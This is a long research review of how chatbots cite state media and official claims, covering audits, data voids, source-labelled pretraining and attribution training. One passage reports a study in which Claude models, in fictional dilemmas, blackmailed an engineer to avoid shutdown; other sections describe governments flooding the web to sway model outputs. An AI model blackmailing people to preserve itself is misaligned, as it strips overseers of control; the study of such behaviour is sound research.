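Other auditors count how often chatbots cite state outlets. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in five languages. Russian state media or other sites linked to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers. The figure was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded material to support a fixed opinion, such as a list of war crimes by Ukrainians.

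Two other studies found higher rates. In one, reported by News Times (2026), 35% of four chatbots' answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media. The other, by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, found state-aligned sources in 57% of answers, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The studies used different questions and may have defined state sources differently, so the higher figures don't show that the problem is growing. NPR found that AI answers mostly cited such sites about as often as ordinary search results did.

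Linking to state media can be appropriate. An answer about what Russia wants from peace talks needs Russian sources and only has to say whose they are, but a count of links doesn't show whether it does. Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies either block Russian state sources or label them with their origin and ownership. Labelling seems better for most questions, but a label based on the web address can be wrong. ChatGPT, for example, cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

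### Deliberate feeding or missing news?

*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported a NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots. The chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding the web so that chatbots would absorb its stories, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

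In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered a more mundane explanation, *data voids*. These are topics on which credible sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

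All 34 citations came from narrow questions, 14 from questions that NewsGuard had used and 20 from questions that the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

The two explanations are compatible. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda exploits gaps in online information, which a government can fill on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites don't seem to target these gaps, since they translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the topic. But bulk publishing fills gaps anyway, because some of what the sites publish will be the only material on its subject. The study by Alyukov and colleagues also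 can't rule out an effect through pretraining, since a citation shows only what a chatbot retrieved.

Their main finding still looks right. Pravda sites rarely appear where good coverage exists, and Maristany de las Casas found only two links to them in 300 answers. But chatbots didn't always identify the sites when they cited them. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, about a third presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports".

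### The village of Volnoye

The audit that comes closest to testing attribution is *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for disinformation risk. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. The table converts GDI's percentages into shares of each model's 128 answers.

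| What the answer did with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Attributed it, with no judgement | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Many audits would have merged some of these rows, making the two models look equally bad. Both repeated about 70% of the claims, but Claude was three times as likely to add a warning or a correction.

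One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral once answered that "Russia has taken control of the village of Volnoye" and named the Russian defence ministry as its source, with no caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry, noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and listed the independent monitors whose confirmation it had looked for and not found. GDI says Russia had not taken the village. A lack of news coverage couldn't establish that for such a small place, but Claude's answer would have been good whether or not Russia had taken it.

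Mistral's answers were also inconsistent. When it was asked about Volnoye eight times, its answers fell into all four rows of the table. Testing each question only once would not have revealed this.

GDI, which supplies advertisers with lists of sites to avoid, also tested blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but answers agreed with the claim about as often in both conditions (10 of 34 in one and 13 of 34 in the other). These results give no sign that blocking helps, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

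### State media without a label

An assistant usually can't name the source of text it learned in pretraining, and some of that text originally came from governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for wording from Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and from articles on a study app linked to the Communist Party. They found long matching passages in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

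Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media by web address in a different collection and found that it made up 0.2% of Chinese pages, which is almost exactly 12% of 1.64%. The agreement must be partly luck, because the two teams used different lists of outlets, but it suggests that searching by web address misses most of the state's text.

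Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. After 64,000, its description of China had changed from autocratic to democratic.

When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The researchers also compared commercial models' answers about 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language, relative to English. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models and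 found the same pattern.

The comparison between countries is a correlation, and other differences between languages could explain part of it. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own, and they think the influence has so far been unintentional. Their results concern how favourable an answer is, not whether it presents a particular unverified claim as fact. But they identify a way for a government's view to reach users in the assistant's own voice, with no link to check.

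Among the web pages that Li and colleagues examined, state media's share of English pages peaked at about 0.6% in 2017, but state media made up 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. State-controlled outlets supplied more than half of the state media pages in both of those languages. Retrieval can add to state media's influence. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles for foreign readers moved the answers most.

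### Breaking news and forged notices

An assistant has to establish that a statement is official before it can weigh it as one. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested this since February 2026 by asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims its reporters were about to check. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but didn't say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate is unknown.

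Most of the errors were about pictures and videos, but some involved public bodies. Models described a fake council poster as official. One Gemini model attributed statements about flag displays to City of York Council that the council hadn't made, and Grok treated an unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence for a political story. Grok had earlier made the opposite mistake, which a test that rewarded only doubt would miss. It misidentified a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a London rally as footage of a 2020 protest.

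Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI also said that the test didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Both points make the errors a poor guide to what most users see. The follow-up questions, which Full Fact asked after publishing each article, are more informative. Several models then corrected the error, often citing the article, while others repeated it. But in breaking news, users tend to ask before any such article exists.

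### How two studies graded sources

The largest study of assistants and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant problem in 45%, according to ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Library Learning Space reports that sourcing was the weakest point, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing.

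The study followed a smaller one by the BBC in February 2025 and found some improvement. The broadcasters hoped to repeat it regularly, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared. They have a stake in the results, since they complain in the same report that assistants take traffic away from publishers. The 31% covers every kind of sourcing error, including links to the wrong article, so it doesn't measure how often assistants presented a minister's claim as fact.

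Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, rated the credibility of the sources that assistants cited. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, each worded in six ways. Between 71% and 86% of the rated sources were credible, and no more than about 2% were clearly unreliable. But because GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site.

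The researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported each statement, and found that they did for 74% to 86% of statements. This check is useful for catching invented claims, but two scoring rules make it unsuitable for official ones. Government websites automatically count as credible, and statements that attribute a claim to someone else don't count towards the score. For example, an assistant that writes "The ministry met its housing target" and links to the ministry's press release gets full marks for a credible source and a supported statement. It would get no credit for the more careful sentence "The ministry says it met its housing target".

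### The user's own government

Most of these audits use stories already shown to be false, because a grader needs to know the right answer. Many of the stories come from Russia, China or Iran. The correction is often online, which makes the chatbots' task easier. When a ministry announces that it has met its own target, the only material online may be the announcement and newspaper stories based on it. The Volnoye case is similar in that respect, though its source was a foreign army at war.

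None of these audits tests unverified claims by a user's own government or by a company, though a few come close. NewsGuard's 2025 audit covered companies and brands, but only with claims known to be false. Waight and colleagues' comparison of 37 countries approximates people asking about their own government in their own language, but it measures only how favourable the answers are. They also concluded from a small side study of vaccine schedules in 59 countries that institutions other than state media can influence models. That influence is mostly welcome, since health authorities set the schedules.

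The countries an audit covers also affect what it can detect. In 2025, State Media Monitor, a database that both NPR and Li and colleagues used to identify state outlets, reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. The United States supplies more of the English-language state media pages in Li and colleagues' data than any other country, and under the new classification 58% of those pages come from state-controlled outlets. An audit that tests only Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories would not detect an assistant that repeated Voice of America's claims without attribution.

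## Can pretraining teach a model which sources to trust?

An assistant that searches the web can see whose page it is reading, but a model in pretraining often can't, because developers usually reduce web pages to plain text and discard the address, publisher and date. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, point out that this leaves the model with only the patterns in the text. The model then has to work out from the words alone whether a ministry wrote a press release or an auditor wrote a report.

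Models do pick up clues from how a text is written. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each, for example one in the style of a newspaper and one in the style of a novel. They then *fine-tuned* LLaMA-2-7B on both, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of text. Afterwards the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version 64% of the time. The figure was 61% for newspapers over social media and 60% for correct spelling over bad spelling.

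Li and colleagues think models learn which features go with text that agrees with most other text. To test this, they began some statements with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, and varied how much other text backed each group of newspapers. The model had almost no preference when the groups had equal backing, but when the backing was unequal it came to favour the group with more, even on new facts where each side had only one statement.

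Trusting formal writing and trusting widely repeated claims would both favour official bodies, whether or not they deserve it. Press releases are formal and well spelled, and ten newspapers that copy the same release can look like ten sources that agree. Researchers have tried several ways of giving models better information about sources during training.

### Naming the document

The most direct way is to give each document an identifier and train the model to cite it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) did this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They made 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people (for example, "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams"). They built each document's identifier from the people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

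The researchers first continued pretraining a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, on all the documents with the identifiers included. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the supporting document, using questions about only half of the documents. They tested it on the other half, which had appeared in pretraining but not in the citation fine-tuning.

Putting the identifier once at the start or end of each document worked badly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document and not to single facts. Putting it after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47% of the time. But repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer, and the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. A method with less overhead kept the identifier at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before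 citing it.

Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one original document, but the steel company's 40% appears in a press release and ten newspapers. A model that cited one of the newspapers would be citing a document in its training data, but the citation wouldn't show where the claim came from. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, to save money. This seems backwards for official claims, because readers most need to know the source when nobody can vouch for it.

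It is easier for a model to name the broad collection an answer came from than the specific document. In *DebugLM* (2026), researchers trained models to state which dataset an answer came from. A version of Llama 3 8B was right 96% of the time on average across five datasets. A separate small model that read only the finished answers was right 98% of the time, so the datasets were probably easy to tell apart.

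### Web addresses before the text

Most web collections record each page's address, so developers can label documents by source with almost no extra work. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of each document. The model could read the name but wasn't trained to predict it. For the last 10% of training, they left the names out. This "cooldown" is necessary because users don't type a web address before their questions. A model that had seen site names throughout training averaged 50.3 across ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a standard model.

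With the cooldown, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the addresses reduced the data required by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains at four model sizes and with three collections of text.

Putting a web address before a question also changes how a model trained this way answers. On a test of common sense, the model got 60.9% right after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model may just be writing the kind of answer each site would contain, rather than trusting one site more than the other. Scores on common-sense questions also rose after factquizmaster.com, an address the researchers made up, so that gain can't come from a reputation the site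 had earned.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) found every tested model far from perfect at media literacy and names this general approach as a possible remedy. But the evidence that the approach teaches models about reliability is weak, because the addresses work just as well when they are unreadable.

### Scrambled addresses

Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and used the same string for every page from that site. The average score was still 56.7. The model seems to have benefited from being told which documents came from the same site, and it didn't need to recognise Wikipedia by name.

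The scrambled addresses don't show whether a model learns which sources to trust, because it could still learn that pages under one random string are often wrong. The researchers also tried labels that describe a page's topic, such as "technology leader biography", and the model scored 56.6. A topic label groups careful biographies with invented ones, so it is a poor guide to which sources to trust. Gao and colleagues leave two explanations open. The model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or it may organise what it reads better without learning anything about each group's quality. The topic-label result makes the second explanation seem more likely, at least for most of the gain.

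Other researchers have had mixed results. Fan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gain from the method with a cooldown, possibly because they used different text and tests. But they found that including full web addresses with 90% of documents throughout training helped. A model trained this way matched a standard model trained on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples.

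They also tried a label closer to a reliability grade, a score for how educational each page was, but it didn't help. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) traced this at least partly to the score having only three levels. A version at least ten times finer saved about as much training as the web address did. But an educational page isn't necessarily true, and all these studies measure general knowledge, so none of them shows what a model does when a ministry and an auditor disagree.

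### When labels make a model worse

Training with labels can also stop a model from learning to recognise a source without labels. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated sequences of symbols from 32 possible grammars, each formed by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. A label could state which set applied at a given level. Half of the training sequences had labels.

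At test time the model received the beginning of a sequence, with no labels, and had to finish it grammatically. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Levels labelled in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

With only five symbols to go on, the models that had trained with three or five labels almost always failed. With 25 symbols they did as well as the model that had trained without labels, or slightly better. The researchers explain this by splitting the task in two. With the source in place of the grammar, the split looks like this:

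P(text | prompt) = sum over sources of P(text | prompt, source) × P(source | prompt)

The first factor is what a given source would write next, and the second is a guess, based on the prompt, at which source it is. Labels make the first factor easier to learn, but they give the model less practice at the second, because in half of its training the label already identifies the source. A long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. This explanation also fits the finding by Fan and colleagues that web addresses helped only with longer prompts.

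Users often ask short questions, such as "Did the ministry meet its housing target?", that contain few clues about which documents the model should draw on. A model trained with addresses might do worse on these questions than one trained without them. This is only a guess based on experiments with artificial grammars, and Gao and colleagues' cooldown may reduce the problem, but it's a reason to test such models on short questions too.

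### Two countries, two right answers

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) found in *MAPLE* that source labels can change a model's answer to a factual question. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without each article's web address, country and continent in front. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" Each question came in two versions that differed only in the country given before it. A model passed if it ranked the right country's answer above the other country's in both versions.

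Both models were given the country at test time, so the comparison isolates what they had learned from labels in training. The labels raised the pass rate from 6.0% to 7.8% at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% at 3 billion. These gains are small, and model size had a much larger effect. The address alone provided most of the benefit, partly because it often includes a country code and identifies the news outlet. Labels couldn't make up for missing text, since models that had not been trained on news from a continent did worse on that news with or without labels.

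Mukherjee and colleagues recommend keeping such information in training collections, which seems sensible and takes little effort. But the right answers to their questions vary by country, whereas whether a housing target was met does not depend on who reports it. A model that has learned what the ministry and the auditor would each report on their websites still has to determine which one is right.

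### A tag with a track record

The best evidence that training can affect which sources a model trusts comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023). "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it is "implicit" here because nobody designed the training to produce it.

The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz". A *definition* linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "qwerty" is a tag that stands in for a source. The tags were also random, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them beforehand. Other training examples were questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen." Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them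 itself.

In this illustration of the design, "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "zxcvbn" the unreliable one.

| Stage | Definition | Questions and answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | zxcvbn abc Socrates | Don't fit Socrates |
| 2 | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | zxcvbn qwe Curie | None |

In the first stage, the model could learn that "qwerty" definitions helped it predict the answers and "zxcvbn" definitions didn't. The second stage had only definitions about new people, so the model couldn't learn from it which ones to believe. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition. If the model had learned only about Cleopatra and Socrates in the first stage, it should have done equally well with both tags.

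The 2.8-billion-parameter model did better with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, each with fresh random strings, and it was larger when the question was simply "What is the name of bgn?" The model had memorised both kinds of definition and could predict them almost equally well, so the difference came from making more use of the reliable ones.

One result doesn't fit the idea that models learn to trust a tag because of its good record. The researchers included a third tag that the model had never seen before the second stage. On the direct question about names, definitions with this new tag did better than those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why, but when they combined both stages into one, the reliable tag did better.

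They also varied how reliable the tags were. When a tag was right half the time, the model correctly ignored it. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, the model absorbed *false* definitions with the good tag more than *true* ones with the bad tag, even though the questions and answers in its training contradicted the false ones. So a model can believe a rare error from a source that is nearly always right over a correction from a source with a bad record.

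### Why might a tag change what a model learns?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation concerns the *gradient*, the direction in which a training example pushes the model's internal numbers. A push from one example can help or hurt the model on others. The usual measure of how well two pushes agree is

similarity = (d · q) / (|d| × |q|)

where d is the push from a definition and q the push from a question about the same person. The dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and |d| is the length of d. If d is (3, 4) and q is (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96, so learning the definition also helps with the question. If q is (−4, 3), the similarity is 0, and the definition can be learned without affecting the answer.

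The first stage may cause training on definitions with the reliable tag to change the model in the same direction as training on the matching questions. The researchers measured this before the model had seen any second-stage definitions, and the two directions were more similar for the reliable tag. The theory also predicts a weaker effect when the model learns from many examples at once. The effect was weaker in that case, but the model also did worse at everything, so it's hard to draw a conclusion.

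Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to retrieve mainly from one of them. The evidence for this is mixed. In the standard order, where the tag comes before the alias, a probe of the model's activations as it answered a question about the alias couldn't detect which tag the definition had carried. The probe could detect the tag when the alias came first. In the standard order, then, the model probably doesn't retrieve the tag and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition.

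A third account is that the model learns to read the tags as "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related account, in which the model infers the level of source reliability that best explains the rest of its training data. Both accounts describe the result well, but neither explains how ordinary training would produce it.

If the probe's failure means what it seems to, a model could learn less from a ministry's statements than from an auditor's and still be unable to identify afterwards which of the claims it learned came from the ministry.

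### Larger models and plain warnings

Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed the effect in models with about 1 billion parameters, and found that it was stronger in larger models. They repeated the experiment with LLaMA-2-7B and two other model families. Around the same time, in *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. The descriptions came from two invented sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, further text showed which source was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

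When TechNews had always been right, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time. When TechNews had been right 75% of the time, the model still did so 92% of the time. Always following the more reliable source is the best way to guess, but a quarter of those answers would be wrong, so an assistant that stated them all without qualification would sound too sure. Early results were inconclusive on a harder task, in which the model had to behave like the chatbot instead of describing it.

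All of this work used small sets of artificial text, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues name real training data as the next step. Later work on plainer labels is discouraging. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. According to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted even when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Adding specific corrections, such as the real winner's name, only lowered the rate of belief across six claims to about 40%.

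The two findings can be reconciled. In the tag experiment, the unreliable source had been wrong about a thousand people before the test, and the model still learned some of that source's claims. A written warning has no such track record in the fine-tuning data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried replacing the tags with "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. The model then did better on the "is" statements than the "is not" statements when asked for a name, but not when asked for facts such as where the person had lived. Writing "unverified government claim" above each press release will therefore probably do little to fix the problem.

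### From knowing a source to naming it

An assistant has to identify a claim's source, give the claim the right weight, and tell the user where it came from. Being able to do one of these doesn't mean it can do the others. Khalifa and colleagues' model could often name the document behind an answer, but its training didn't reward it for discounting a document. The model with the tags gave more weight to one source, but it hadn't been trained to mention sources.

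A model may give a source's claims the wrong weight even when it is told how reliable the source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions along with a predictor's answer and stated reliability. With four options, an answer from a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess and should change nothing, while an answer from one that is right 0% of the time must be wrong. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further towards it when the predictor was right 1% of the time than when it was right 5% of the time.

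Telling the user where a claim came from is partly a habit, which developers can train after pretraining. But that training can only use the information about sources that the model retained from pretraining. If pretraining merged a ministry's announcement with the newspaper reports that copied it, a model later trained to write "the ministry says" will have no reliable basis for when to use the phrase.

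### One label for a whole ministry

Suppose a developer solved all these problems and gave every publisher an accurate reliability score. A housing ministry publishes 100 claims. Ninety-five are routine figures, such as the number of building permits, and 94 of those are right. The other five are announcements about its own performance, and three of those are right. The ministry's score is therefore 97%.

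That label is about right for the permits (99%) but far too high for the announcements (60%). Lowering it to 60% would be worse, because the model would then doubt 95 mostly sound figures to be careful about five. The Admiralty code has the same fault because it gives each source a single letter. The tag experiment suggests that, given a high average for the ministry, the model might believe its false announcement over a correct report from a source with a worse record.

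The scores are also open to dispute. Liao and Cao compared a model's assessments of newspapers with professional ratings, but they treat those ratings as one standard rather than the truth, partly because the ratings centre on the English-speaking world.

A better label would identify both the publisher and the kind of claim, so that "housing ministry, permits" and "housing ministry, own targets" had separate track records. Researchers have begun to study how much a source's record on one kind of claim should affect trust in its other claims. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants identical records and compares natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. A similar comparison between a ministry's claims about permits and its claims about itself would be more useful here.

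Even with finer labels, a model needs evidence about which claims are false. In the tag experiment, the questions and answers provided that evidence for the definitions, much as an audit would. But most ministry announcements are never audited. If the only other text about the housing target comes from newspapers that repeat the ministry's claims, the ministry will appear always right in the training data, especially on subjects that nobody checked.

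## Can later training or retrieval preserve attribution?

Developers can try to restore attribution lost in pretraining through post-training or with documents retrieved for each question. The right remedy depends on whether the model lacks a claim's source, gives the source too little weight, or leaves it out of the answer.

### A training pair from the steel company

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of good answers. Two examples that differ only in the evidence are better than one, because the model could learn from a single example to write "the company says" every time. In both, the user asks whether the steel company cut its emissions last year.

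| Search results | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company's press release and two newspaper stories that quote it | "Probably. The company says its emissions fell by 40%, but I found no outside measurement." | "Yes. The company cut its emissions by 40%." |
| The same, plus a report by auditors who used their own instruments | "Yes, by 40%. Independent auditors confirmed the figure." | "The company claims that it cut its emissions by 40%." |

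Training raises the probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. The model has to attribute in the first row but not in the second, so it can't get both right by always attributing or never attributing. Other pairs could replace the boast with an admission, or swap the names of two governments.

A model can reliably attribute a figure only if the search results include its source. If developers reward the model for writing "the company says" when nothing in the input shows who produced the figure, they teach it to guess. Meta AI attributed a false story to Le Point, which shows how misleading a wrong source can be.

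### Scoring both mistakes

In reward training, the model writes its own answers and a grader, often another model, scores them. A rubric for attribution might look like this, with invented points:

| What the grader finds | Points |
|---|---|
| The answer states an interested party's unconfirmed claim as fact | −2 |
| The answer puts "says" in front of a routine or independently confirmed fact | −1 |
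| The answer names a source or a check that is not in the documents | −3 |
| The answer gives no judgement although the documents support one | −1 |

The mix of questions matters as much as the points. Suppose 90% of the training questions call for attribution. A model that attributes everything then loses an average of only 0.1 points per answer under the second rule, so it gains little by learning when to leave attribution out. If half the questions call for attribution, it loses 0.5. Developers therefore need plenty of questions that don't call for attribution, such as those about birth counts and train fares, even though the training is meant for press releases.

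Human raters could undo all this. Many developers ask people to choose between two answers, then train a *reward model* to predict the choices. A common formula is

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If raters choose "Yes. The company cut its emissions by 40%" over the more careful answer 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The rubric takes 2 points off the same answer. If the developer adds the two scores, the rubric needs a weight of more than 0.2 for the careful answer to score higher overall. If 80% of raters prefer the confident answer, it needs a weight of about 0.7. Raters who see only the answers and not the documents can't know that the confident answer has dropped the source, so those who choose it aren't necessarily careless.

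It is unclear how often raters do this with official claims. The nearest evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who trained Claude models to behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why*. Selecting training answers with the preference model that Anthropic used in training from human feedback worked worse than selecting them with a language model acting as a judge. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looked like in that setting.

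### Teaching the reasons

The dilemmas tested, for instance, whether a model would blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to work openly and within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

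The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and Claude explained what to do and why. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, reducing misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right, and that demonstrations alone are often insufficient. Their results support this fairly well but don't isolate the effect of teaching the reasons. When they skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways at once.

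The equivalent for attribution would be a conversation in which a charity worker asks whether her leaflet can say that the ministry met its housing target. The assistant would explain that the ministry counted the houses itself, that the minister benefits from the figure, and that readers will assume someone has checked it. The developer would then test whether the assistant is more careful when it summarizes press releases itself.

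In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. An assistant might likewise explain why sources matter, then leave them out of a table it writes.

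Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tested attribution. Attribution also differs from refusing to blackmail people because a model can overdo it. Refusing blackmail is right practically every time, so it is good for a model to generalize that lesson widely. If it generalized a lesson about doubting press releases as widely, it could become sceptical of every source.

### Labels on retrieved documents

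Retrieval can supply the source along with the text, but the model has to use that information. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility and trained models on about 15,000 examples to take the labels into account, an approach they called *credibility-aware generation*. They gave GPT-3.5 the right answers and had it write explanations that referred to the labels, and the models learned to produce similar explanations.

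One test had 480 questions about the news. In the hardest version, three of every four documents were fake stories written by language models. The score is the share of the model's replies that contained the right answer.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Trained to use labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.204 | 0.315 | 0.613 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.483 |
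| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.430 | 0.279 | Not trained |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.231 | 0.408 | Not trained |

Labels alone helped most of these models a little and made the largest LLaMA model worse. Training helped much more, though not all of the gain came from learning about labels. Pan and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 7B on the same questions without labels or explanations. When tested with labels, that model scored 0.383, which is most of the gain from 0.213 to 0.442. Training with labels made a clearer difference on questions about recent events, where old documents were the problem. The model trained with labels scored 0.826 on these, and the one trained without them scored 0.589.

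The labels in the fake news test were also always right, since the researchers knew which stories were fake. For real documents, they proposed this rule:

credibility = min(relevance − age penalty, source reliability)

Each part has three levels, and the first term can't fall below 1. Suppose a document loses one level for every 30 days of age. An audit published 70 days ago drops from high to low, while a press release published yesterday stays high if the developer rates the company as a reliable source. The rule would therefore lead the model to trust the company's own claim over the audit.

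A developer could lower the score of any self-report nobody has checked. The press release and the old audit would then both score low, and the model couldn't tell the user why. It seems better to pass on the separate facts: who published the document, whose conduct it describes, who measured that conduct, and when.

Pan and colleagues found that keeping low-rated documents with labels worked better than the simpler approach of discarding them, because discarding documents based on imprecise ratings can remove useful information. Deleting the press release would also leave the assistant unable to answer a user who asks what the company said.

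### Newer labels and rankings

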